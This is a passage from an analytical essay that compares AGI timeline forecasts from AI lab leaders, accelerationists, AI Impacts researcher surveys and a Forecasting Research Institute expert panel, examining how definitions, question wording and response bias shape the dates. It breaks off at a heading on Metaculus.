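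After that, he said, the date depends on how fast the loop closes. AI can't speed up every part of the loop, because factories have to make the chips and training a model takes time. He could easily see it taking a few years but found it very hard to see it taking longer.

In the same month he published another essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* reports that he thought powerful AI could be two years away, which would be early 2028. Lockwood quotes a looser forecast from the essay, "much less than 5 years", with a further one to five years before the technology spreads through office jobs. These statements are compatible, but they allow a much wider range of dates than "2026 or 2027" did.

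Amodei also relies on the recent trend, pointing out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. This supports the coding part of his argument well, but it is weaker evidence about the many kinds of work in which a computer can't quickly check whether a result is good.

His recent essays give less precise dates. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He didn't name a year for powerful AI, but he said that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He evidently still thinks those levels are near, since a year or two would matter little to someone who expected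 them in 2050.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement is the loop he described at Davos, and his near date depends on it running quickly. If lawmakers adopt such limits, powerful AI could arrive later than he forecast even if he was right about the technology.

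### Hassabis and the missing ingredients

Hassabis, sitting beside Amodei at Davos, gave a later date than he did. When Minton Beddoes reminded Hassabis that a year earlier he had put a 50% chance on AGI by the end of the decade, he said he was "still on the same kind of timeline". He is unusual among lab leaders in giving a probability. Lockwood also records an older estimate of his, that AGI would "start to emerge" between 2030 and 2035.

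Hassabis disagrees with Amodei about how far success in coding will spread. He said that coding and mathematics are easier to automate partly because a computer can verify the answers. In chemistry or physics, someone may have to run an experiment to check whether a compound works or a prediction is correct, which takes longer. He also thinks coming up with a good question or a new theory is much harder than solving a problem somebody has already posed. He believes AI will be able to do this too, but "there may be one or two missing ingredients".

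Some of this is compatible with Amodei's argument. AI research is mostly done on computers, so an AI might become very good at it before it is any good at chemistry, and then help to find whatever is missing. Hassabis acknowledged that a self-improvement loop could speed up progress if it works, but said it remains to be seen whether the loop can close without a human in it. New coding results might not settle their disagreement, which is about what comes after coding.

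By October 2026 Hassabis was giving 2028 or 2029 as his date for AGI. If that date still depends on solving the problems he had listed in April, it is less reliable than a date based on scaling alone, because a company can't schedule a discovery the way it can schedule a larger training run.

### Musk's date and a much later one

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to build AGI and said it might come as soon as 2025 or 2026, according to Goldman. He had moved on to announcing superintelligence by November 2026.

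Not every head of an AI company expects AGI soon. Lockwood notes that Robin Li, the chief executive of the Chinese company Baidu, said it was more than ten years away. Li was also selling large language models, so commercial interest alone can't explain the near dates that his American rivals give.

### How much they expect scale to do

In April 2026 Greg Brockman made a stronger claim for the present approach than Altman has. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said OpenAI had settled the long debate over how far text models could go: "it is going to go to AGI." The company was acting on this belief at the time by giving up video generation and concentrating on its language models.

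Altman had told Forbes earlier in the year that AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though not a big one. The apparent disagreement between OpenAI's president and its chief executive may be only a difference in vocabulary. Brockman's "text models" include systems trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, and the first of those could count as a medium-sized breakthrough or as one more thing to scale up. Ilya Sutskever, who once led OpenAI's researchers in chants of "Feel the AGI!", has moved further and now expects progress to depend more on research than on scale.

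Amodei relies on scale more than the other lab leaders do, but even he no longer relies on it alone. He expects larger and better-trained models first to become good enough at research to speed up their own development, and then to be able to make discoveries that people haven't made. Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* relies on the same mechanism. This agreement between a lab leader and a risk advocate is more specific than the slogan "scaling leads to AGI", and easier to test because it predicts that AI research itself will speed up.

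### From AGI to an automated researcher

In October 2025, two months after Altman called AGI a less than useful term, OpenAI set two goals that did not use the term. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said during a livestream that he expected AI to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, wrote that the system planned for 2028 could handle entire research projects on its own.

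These goals are easier to judge than "AGI by 2028". Each has a month attached, and each concerns a job that OpenAI's own employees do, so the company can compare the AI's work with theirs. (Altman has also offered a vaguer replacement. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* reports his suggestion that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. Nobody knows how to measure that.)

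On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met the intern goal. It used "intern" to mean a human-directed system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days.

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. These figures show that researchers find the agents worth running. But they measure running time and spending, so an agent that works for eight hours and produces nothing useful still adds a full workday to the total.

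Evidence about results is more relevant but less impressive. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, excluding cases where the outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex. This doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, since an intern needs supervision too, but it does suggest that agents need substantial help on tasks lasting several days.

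OpenAI reported that its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but noted that they also had much more computing power. It expects the work that agents can't do to become the bottleneck as they take over the rest, and it doesn't expect research to speed up as fast as the use of agents grows.

The goal for March 2028 is much harder. Fortune (2026) describes the planned system as one that could set its own research questions, which is close to what Hassabis calls the highest level of scientific creativity. In August 2026, high-level planning was a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents produced, and people still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue. Getting from an intern to a researcher therefore means automating the work that agents have done least so far. OpenAI also promised to slow or stop development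 of systems that it can't adequately safeguard.

March 2028, the target for an automated researcher, is also hard to reconcile with Altman's own date for AGI. He expects an internal AGI by the end of 2026, about fifteen months earlier. If AGI can outperform people at most economically valuable work, it is odd that it couldn't yet do the work of the researchers who built it. Perhaps AI research is an exception to that "most", or perhaps Altman means something less capable than AGI as the charter defines it.

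OpenAI's research target can at least be compared with the forecast of Kokotajlo, one of the best-known people warning about AI risk. By August 2026, one of his methods gave spring 2028 for an automated coder, and his model has AI mastering the choice of experiments only after that. OpenAI is aiming for a system that can do both by March 2028. It may not think it has a 50% chance of meeting that target, so the date isn't equivalent to a median forecast. But if OpenAI means the target literally, it expects AI to be able to do AI research sooner than Kokotajlo does.

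## What accelerationists have said about dates and scaling

Risk forecasters and lab leaders have published many dates for AGI. The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) wrote mainly about physics, markets and the danger of regulation, so it is harder to tell whether they hold the belief that critics such as Molly White attribute to them. Guillaume Verdon predicted in 2023 that scaling would run short of data. Marc Andreessen trusts the scaling laws but thinks both enthusiasts and doomers overestimate how fast the world will change. Ege Erdil, who co-founded a startup that aims to automate work, thought in 2025 that AI able to do any remote job was about 30 years away. All three want faster progress, but that doesn't mean they expect AGI soon.

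### The founding notes

In July 2022 Verdon, writing as "Beff Jezos", published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which lists the movement's ideas. He starts from a theory of life, credited to the physicist Jeremy England, in which matter rearranges itself to capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and turn more of it into entropy. Verdon concludes that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter has become better at this. He treats evolution as a special case of this process, because organisms that replicate use up more free energy. He sees intelligence as a way for living things to find resources, and he calls capitalism a form of intelligence because companies and states compete for resources too. He argues that people should speed this process up and let markets find the uses of each new technology.

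Verdon's argument is about which futures are more probable in the long run, and it doesn't require AGI by any particular year. If physics does favour intelligence in this way, it has done so since life began, so the argument gives no reason to expect AGI in 2030 rather than 2130. Verdon uses the term "AGI" only for his opponents, whom he calls "AGI alarmists" and "anti-AGI factions" of effective altruism, and he discusses no actual AI system.

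Verdon calls the destination the "technocapital singularity" and describes it as an asymptotic limit. A curve approaches its asymptote without reaching it, so taken literally, the singularity has no arrival date.

One line in the notes does resemble the scaling hypothesis. Verdon suggests that consciousness appears when intelligence passes some threshold, a "phase transition achievable by more scale and more optimization/evolution". Gwern had a similar idea about sophisticated behaviour emerging in larger networks. But Verdon is writing about consciousness, not AGI, and doesn't say where the threshold lies. The line also applies equally to brains evolving over millions of years and to bigger data centres.

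### Scaling without enough data

In March 2023, Verdon and bayeslord, the pseudonymous co-founder of e/acc, talked with Andreessen in a live audio discussion on Twitter. A rough transcript circulates as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* ("pmarca" is Andreessen's username). Someone had just leaked the parameters of LLaMA, Meta's language model, and Andreessen asked whether the large AI companies or the hackers would win.

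Verdon said, "We know these scaling laws can't scale forever if you don't have the data." He expected developers to use up what they could collect from the internet. After that, he thought the useful data would be private, and companies would train specialised language models in-house on their own records and processes. He thought a company combining many such models would itself be a superintelligence.

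The Chinchilla formula has the same implication. Verdon, the movement's founder, predicted the limits of scaling in 2023, more than a year before reports that larger pretraining runs were disappointing developers. His prediction counts against the claim that accelerationists simply believed in scaling.

His other argument is weaker. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem to argue that one model can't be best at everything. The theorem proves that no learning method beats the others on average across all possible problems, but most possible problems have no pattern to learn. Real problems share a lot of structure, which is why GPT-3 could do tasks nobody had trained it for.

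Verdon gave no date for this shift to smaller models, and by his own account it hadn't happened three years later. In 2026 he told the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold that Anthropic had concentrated too much power in its model Mythos, and that this would matter less if OpenAI and xAI had models of the same class. Either large models had not yet reached the limit he predicted, or reaching it did not have the effect he expected.

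In the 2023 discussion, bayeslord left open how long the scaling laws would keep working. If they stopped soon, there would be a lot of spare computing power and AI would spread widely. If they kept working for a while, bayeslord thought, models that did "a very wide range of things well" were pretty close, and so was another step change. If the next advance needed far more computing power, a few companies would become more dominant over the next couple of years.

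OpenAI released GPT-4 that same month, so bayeslord was right about the step change. This forecast is the closest either founder came in the discussion to the belief that critics describe. It still differs from that belief, because bayeslord made it conditional on scaling, and a model can do many things well without matching people across most cognitive work.

In the same conversation, Andreessen imagined that if the large companies kept locking their models down, "renegade kids" would spend the next 100 years trying to unlock them. The hypothetical was offhand, but someone who expected superintelligence within a few years would probably not picture kids spending a century trying to outwit it.

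### Why Verdon gives no date

In December 2023, soon after Forbes identified him, Verdon told Lex Fridman that he disliked the term AGI because it makes the human mind the standard for intelligence (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). He had worked on AI for quantum computers, which can represent things that no brain or ordinary computer can represent efficiently. He thinks that human intelligence is one point in a very large space, and that people will have to accept this as they accepted that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe.

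When Fridman asked Verdon how far away a singularity was, Verdon gave no year and said he was not sure he believed in a singularity at a single point in time. Earlier, he had doubted that AI would have a "fast takeoff", a sudden jump to far greater ability, and had contrasted hyperbolic growth with exponential growth.

The difference between exponential and hyperbolic growth matters for forecasting a date. Suppose some measure of AI's ability is growing by 10% a year. If the rate stays at 10%, growth is exponential, and after ten years the measure is about 2.7 times as high. If the rate instead rises in proportion to the measure, growth is hyperbolic. The measure doubles in five years, is ten times as high after nine, and becomes infinite after ten. A hyperbolic curve therefore implies a specific date, while a forecaster using an exponential curve has to choose a threshold to get one.

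Verdon expected the gentler curve because of his own work. He had spent nearly a decade using AI to engineer matter, and he found it much harder than people assume when they expect a human-level AI to build nanobots soon after it arrives. He argued that an AI needs many samples from nature, or from an accurate and expensive simulation, before it can predict and control anything. Demis Hassabis makes a similar point about experiments in chemistry and physics. This is a good objection to sudden nanotechnology, but a weaker one to the feedback loop in *AI 2027*, which runs mostly on computers.

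Verdon gave no date for human-level AI, and he distrusts such forecasts in general. When Fridman asked for his probability that AI would kill most or all people, he replied that the future is chaotic. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties about the present grow exponentially, so predictions eventually become worthless. By the same reasoning, nobody could give a meaningful median date for AGI. Verdon's doubts about a singularity don't explain the missing date, because a forecaster can still pick a threshold such as human-level AI and get a date from an exponential trend, as Daniel Kokotajlo often does.

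This argument would also rule out forecasts that are reliable. Weather is chaotic, and nobody can say whether it will rain in Berlin on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Forecasters of AGI mostly extend trends in broad quantities such as computing power, which behave more like the seasons than like a single day's weather. Verdon is also inconsistent, since his near-zero estimate of the risk from AGI is a very confident forecast about a chaotic system.

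He was more definite with Fridman about how researchers would build a general system. He said a language model trained on internet text would be a poor guide to the stock market and would not represent its own uncertainty accurately, so it needs a different kind of AI to complement it. He wanted to combine a human-like AI, acting as a "synthetic scientist", with a physics-based AI that models the world at every scale. He considered this the closest thing to a fully general system. His company Extropic, which had just raised $14.1 million, was designing new hardware for physics-based AI.

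That is not the scaling hypothesis, since his general system requires a new kind of computer and new algorithms to go with it. On the question of method Verdon is closer to Yann LeCun than to Dario Amodei. (He also had something to sell, because an investor who thought that larger language models on Nvidia chips would be enough would have had less reason to fund Extropic.)

### Verdon in 2026

By the time he spoke to Hsu, Verdon had begun calling AGI a "coordinate singularity". To a distant observer, space and time seem to break down at the horizon of a black hole, but an observer falling through it notices nothing unusual. The apparent break comes from the coordinates the distant observer uses to map space and time. Verdon thinks human-level AI looks like a sharp boundary because people have measured intelligence on scales designed around themselves.

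The image fits equally well with Sam Altman's suggestion that AGI might have gone by unnoticed and with AGI arriving in 2050. Verdon's comments to Manifold about current systems show more clearly where he thinks AI stands. He said AI still lacks "physical intelligence", or robots would be successful by now, and that it then has to master biology, followed by matter at the quantum scale. He also thought the smartest people were still smarter than Mythos in many respects, even though their brains run on 20 watts and he guessed that Mythos needs about a megawatt.

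He said that AI would close the gap in energy efficiency, or at least narrow it, over the next decade. By his guess, the gap is a factor of 50,000, so closing it in ten years would require efficiency to roughly triple every year. The real gap is probably smaller, because a cluster of that size can serve many users at once. His forecast covers only the energy needed to run AI, so it doesn't give a date for when AI will match people.

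Verdon still had some faith in computing power, saying that Elon Musk was behind on algorithms but would catch up "with enough computation". He also told Hsu that Anthropic was obsessed with building a "singleton" AI and seemed to be "on the edge" of it. In discussions of AI risk, a singleton usually means a single agent with nobody left to challenge it, and creating one would be a far larger event than reaching AGI.

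If Verdon meant this literally, he expected an AI more powerful than anything in Hassabis's forecast, and sooner. That is hard to reconcile with his view that AI can't yet run a decent robot. More likely he meant that one company was about to get far ahead of the others, which was his main worry throughout the interview. Even on that reading, he thought by 2026 that a very powerful AI was close, and critics can fairly count this remark in their favour.

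### Andreessen on scaling and the pace of change

In the 2023 Twitter discussion, Andreessen called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist". He thought stagnation had been the main problem since the 1970s, and that every year of slow growth deprives people of gains in welfare. He asked whether this was e/acc, and Verdon told him he had "nailed it". This definition of the movement contains no claim about AGI.

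Marc Andreessen's investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), put "AI Timelines" in the subtitle of *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook* (2026). The firm's January 7 summary of the conversation is about business: the cost of AI is collapsing, prices are changing with it, and the market still feels early despite rapid adoption. Andreessen calls AI the largest technology shift he has experienced. Someone could agree with all of this without having any view on AGI.

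He did predict what the industry would look like. According to a translated transcript from the investment site Longport (2026), he expected a few "God models", comparable to supercomputers, to run in huge data centres, with smaller models in layers below them, down to those built into everyday devices. The largest models would stay the smartest, but there would be far more small ones because most work doesn't need that much intelligence. Verdon had predicted a similar spread of small models, but expected it after the large ones stopped growing.

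Andreessen was more specific about scaling that April. According to a summary of Latent Space's *Marc Andreessen introspects on The Death of the Browser, Pi + OpenClaw* (2026), he expected the scaling laws to keep holding. He was convinced that AI would not fall back into another "winter", as it had after earlier waves of enthusiasm, because language models, reasoning, agents and self-improvement were all working at once. (He had sounded less confident in late 2024, when he and Ben Horowitz described models running into a ceiling.)

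This looks like half of the belief that critics describe. But in the same interview, Andreessen argued that AI utopians and doomers are both too optimistic about the pace of change, because they overlook how messy a world of eight billion people is (a16z, *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs*, 2026).

His claim is about how fast society changes, so it is compatible with an early AGI. An accelerationist could expect AGI in 2028 and still expect hospitals, courts and schools to take 20 years to make much use of it. Altman similarly predicted that AGI would arrive sooner than most people think and matter less.

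Andreessen also compared AI's scaling laws to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Unlike Kaplan's formula, Moore's Law includes time, so it can be used to predict how many transistors a chip will have in 2030. The comparison suggests that Andreessen may expect AI to improve as chips did under Moore's Law, steadily for decades and without leading up to any single event.

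Later in 2026, Andreessen emphasised what people will do with AI. In *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026), he described AI to the podcaster Joe Rogan less as a replacement for people than as a universal layer of "cognitive augmentation". He told the author Michael Malice much the same in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (2026). Somebody who expected AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it within a couple of years would need to explain why companies would keep paying people to do most work. Andreessen may have an answer, but augmentation is more natural to expect from AI that remains short of AGI for a long time.

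Other people journalists call accelerationists, such as Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman, do hold something close to the belief that scaling will soon produce AGI. Both lead companies that sell AI or the chips it runs on, and neither needed e/acc's theory of thermodynamics to reach that view.

### Two advocates of automation, 20 years apart

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett have given numerical forecasts, which Verdon avoids. They compared forecasts on a podcast in 2025, while both worked at the research group Epoch AI, and then co-founded Mechanize, which builds environments where AI companies train and test their models. They favour automating work quickly, so their aims are accelerationist whether or not they use the label.

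They first asked when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 35 years away, around 2060. Barnett's was 10 to 15 years away, between 2035 and 2040. Barnett put 30% annual growth somewhat later, around 20 years away, because he was only 70% to 80% sure that the economy would grow that fast even if AI could do everything people do at a reasonable price.

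Erdil also gave a date for an AI that could do any job a person could in principle do remotely, a milestone much closer to AGI than growth is. He put it about 30 years away. In a written discussion with Ajeya Cotra and Kokotajlo in November 2023, he had said 40. He recalled that Cotra's timelines had been like Barnett's and that his own were about ten times as long as Kokotajlo's.

When a future founder of an automation company and a leading risk advocate discussed dates with each other, their estimates differed by a factor of ten, and the risk advocate expected AI sooner. Barnett said on the podcast that his view was about as far from Erdil's as from Amodei's.

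Erdil's long timeline rested on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often find difficult what people find easy. He argued that evolution can't have done much to optimise brains for chess, because computers needed about a 100,000-fold improvement in computing power and software combined to go from average club player to world champion, and human brains differ far less than that in size or energy use. A machine could therefore overtake people at chess fairly easily. Almost everyone, by contrast, can pick up a fork or change a plan when something goes wrong. The small differences between people in these abilities suggest that evolution optimised them heavily, so a machine has further to go to match people.

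Erdil didn't shorten his timeline much when models became very good at mathematics, because employers pay very few people to prove theorems. They pay most workers to carry out ordinary tasks reliably, and he saw no clear trend to extrapolate in how well models do that. For example, one of Anthropic's Claude models had learned every step of a Pokémon game from written guides, yet took about 72 hours to get out of a cave.

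Barnett agreed that ordinary work would matter more than a "country of geniuses", but he pressed Erdil on the direction in which he kept revising his forecast. Barnett argued that forecasters who move a date earlier with every piece of news should expect to do so again, and should move the date now. Erdil answered that he hadn't revised his forecast often enough to show a bias. He admitted that AI companies' revenue, which he trusted more than mathematics scores, had grown faster than he expected. In 2023 he had thought that leading labs might be earning $30 billion to $100 billion a year in ten years' time.

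OpenAI passed the lower end of that range within three years. In August 2026, The Business Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had exceeded $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). METR's time horizons also show the kind of trend that Erdil said was missing, at least for software. Both are evidence against a 30-year wait for AI to automate remote work, but they are weak evidence about the physical skills in his argument.

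### Urgency without a date

A critic could answer that e/acc's urgency gives its date away, since hardly anyone would fight so hard over a technology that was 40 years off. When Reason introduced an interview with Verdon in December 2024, the magazine wrote that his company was working to make sure that AGI "arrives quickly". (The phrase is Reason's, and someone convinced that AGI was coming in two years anyway would have little need to make sure of it.)

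In 2023, however, the founders thought regulation was imminent. In the Twitter discussion, bayeslord recalled interpreting a 2019 paper by Nick Bostrom as a proposal for worldwide surveillance and world government, and then watching Sam Bankman-Fried gain political influence. The fear was that governments would restrict technology fairly quickly. bayeslord called licences for training models a massive risk, and Verdon worried that Nvidia might one day sell chips only to approved organisations. Such rules can last for decades, so someone who expected AGI in 2060 would still have had good reason to oppose them in 2023.

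Like Andreessen's argument about lives lost to delay, the economic case for hurrying doesn't depend on AGI arriving soon. If an economy that normally grows 3% a year doesn't grow for one year, it will be about 3% smaller in every later year than it would have been.

Verdon gave Manifold a version of this argument for intelligence. He models discovery as a Poisson process, in which breakthroughs come at random but at a steady average rate per mind. If one mind makes a breakthrough every thousand years on average, a thousand minds working in parallel would wait about a year for the next one, and a million about nine hours. More intelligence is better at every point on this scale, including well short of AGI. The model assumes that the minds never have to wait for an experiment, but Verdon had told Fridman that waiting for data from nature is what holds AI back.

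An accelerationist's urgency is therefore weak evidence that they expect AGI soon, because these arguments would make them just as impatient if they expected it much later. Erdil is the clearest example. He said that full automation of remote work was 30 years away, and then started a company devoted to automation.

The critics have a better case against Verdon's more recent worries. In 2026 he told Hsu that the greatest danger was a gap in AI power so wide that one company or country could predict and control everyone else. That fear does depend on timing, because if AI that powerful were 40 years away, it would hardly matter which company was ahead in 2026.

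## Surveys, forecasting panels and prediction platforms

Nearly all the dates so far come from people who have taken a public position on how fast AI should advance. Surveys reach a wider group. In December 2024, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, and in spring 2026 a panel of experts gave 2050 for a comparable milestone. Amodei, Hassabis and Kokotajlo all expect AGI well before either date. But the answers change by decades depending on how the question is worded, and none of these surveys samples accelerationists as a group, so they can test only part of the critics' claim.

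### What AI researchers answered

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. It asks them about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as AI that can do every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents must assume that science continues without major disruption. AI Impacts combines their answers into one curve and finds the year when the probability of HLMI reaches 50%.

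The 352 researchers who answered in 2016 put that year at 2061. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reported 2059, a small change after six years of progress in AI. OpenAI then released ChatGPT and GPT-4. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, reported 2047.

AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The 50% date was now 2042.

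HLMI is a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI. Read literally, it excludes a system that could do all office work but couldn't repair a boiler. A researcher could therefore expect AGI in Hassabis's sense some years before 2042 without contradicting the survey.

In the 2023 survey, the researchers' combined forecast also gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. Amodei gave a similar date for powerful AI, but as the likely outcome rather than a 10% chance.

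Researchers in late 2024 gave roughly the date that experts had given a decade earlier, although the samples and wording differ, so the comparison is loose. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), first published in a short version in 2014, Müller and Bostrom reported a poll of experts whose median estimate gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

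### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts instead asks some respondents, chosen at random, when "full automation of labor" will be feasible, meaning that machines could be built to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the 50% date for both questions.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
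| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(The 2022 figure for HLMI is 2060 rather than 2059 because the researchers recalculated it for their later paper.)

Researchers predict that full automation of occupations will become feasible 56 years after HLMI. It should not come later, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can do every occupation. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definition and wording contribute to it. Perhaps "task" makes people think of something narrow, like a test item, while "occupation" makes them think of a whole job, like nursing.

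Whatever the reason, the choice of question affects researchers' forecasts more than everything that happened in AI between 2016 and 2024. A sceptic can truthfully say that AI researchers expect full automation around the end of the century, and an enthusiast that they expect machines to outperform people at everything by 2042. Neither date is a good summary of what researchers believe. The shrinking gap suggests that they are becoming a little more consistent, though their answers still differ widely between the two questions.

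AI Impacts also asks for dates in two ways. Some respondents name the year by which a milestone has a given probability of being reached, and others give the probability that it will be reached by a given year. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, which analysts then have to turn into a complete forecast. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) divides this into fitting a smooth curve to each person's answers and combining the curves, and notes that both steps require judgement.

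For example, suppose an analyst averages the curves and gets a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042. Every researcher might have given that estimate, or half might have been almost certain that HLMI would come by then while the other half thought it almost impossible. In the second case, no researcher holds the view that the average describes.

### Who replies to a survey about AI

About nine in ten of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 didn't take part. If those who did were unusual, their answers could be misleading.

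Most of the argument about response bias in these surveys concerns estimates of risk. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI authors, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The figure made headlines, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to it. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), Paul Christiano estimated how large the bias could be. About 40% of respondents had put the risk at 10% or more. If such people were three times as likely as others to answer, their true share would be about 20%.

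Suppose 18 of 100 researchers are worried. If 30% of the worried researchers and 10% of the others reply to a survey, the worried ones make up about 40% of the replies (5.4 of 13.6). In the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. Correcting for the same threefold difference in response rates would lower that to about 26%, which is still a lot of researchers.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the real bias is much smaller. The invitation doesn't mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. The best evidence comes from people who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median risk was also 5%, and it is hard to believe that alarm about a subject they had hardly considered had drawn them to the survey. (This doesn't rule out people who declined because they found the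 subject silly. AI Impacts' tiny informal poll suggested that about 10% of non-respondents may have declined because of their opinions.)

That defence is weaker for the dates. The 2023 invitation did not mention the questions about extinction, but it described the topic as "the future of AI progress". Researchers who are excited about progress may be more willing to spend 15 minutes on the survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, similarly notes that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

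Other biases would make the date too late. Frontier companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey, so their researchers are probably under-represented. People who studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely as the average researcher to reply in 2023, and those who replied expected HLMI earlier and gave higher estimates of risk. Nobody knows the net effect of these biases. AI Impacts has at least looked for them, whereas by its account a rival survey of more than 4,000 researchers had a response rate of 4% and reported no attempt to measure the effect of non-response.

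### A panel that forecasts every month

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel whose forecasts can be checked against events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events in general.

In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists answered questions about AGI between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The system they had to imagine must be commercially available and must

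- outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, and
- cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The institute asked for the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. If it happened, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

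News stories tend to drop the "if". An expert who gives AGI an 80% chance this century, and 2050 as the median year if it comes, gives it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. The same expert gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the date with an even chance falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (This is approximate, because the institute's figures are medians across many people and needn't describe any one of them.)

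The panel's date is at least eight years later than the AI Impacts date, which is odd because the panel's definition should be easier to meet than HLMI. It leaves out physical work and lets the machine cost five times as much as a person. The panel also answered 16 months later, after a period of fast progress. Part of the explanation may be that AI Impacts asks when something will be feasible, whereas the panel's question requires a product on sale and a majority that recognises it as AGI. Huang and Brockman's claims about GPT-6 Astra suggest that agreement could take a while.

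Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts the dates given by Amodei and Musk with the average expert's view in a recent study. The two do differ, but whether that should reassure anyone depends on how good the experts' forecasts are.

### Experts who expected too little

The panel has forecast METR's time horizons poorly so far. When the spring survey opened, the best model had an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. Within three weeks of the survey's opening, the horizon had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase the median expert expected by the end of the year.

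Their longer forecast looks slow too. The median expert gave an even chance that a model would manage eight-hour tasks at 80% reliability by 2030. Growth from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings, so reaching eight hours in 2030 implies at least 18 months per doubling. METR had measured doubling times of three to six and a half months for the 50% horizon. Superforecasters gave 2028, which still implies a clear slowdown, and the public gave 2037.

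The experts might have good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on spending, and they may also distrust METR's tasks. But the institute concluded in 2026, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked panellists to rate how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that puts electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among those who answered both times, the average rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Roughly 15% of participants raised their rating by more than a point, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

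Errors about benchmarks don't show how wrong anyone is about AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* observes that experts cannot have a track record on an event that has never happened. Fisher and Severini go further and argue that AGI predictions depend largely on beliefs about how technology develops over long periods, which machine learning specialists are not specially qualified to judge, so they want a broader idea of who counts as an expert. This is a fair objection to deferring to AI researchers, but it applies equally to people who run AI companies.

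### Metaculus

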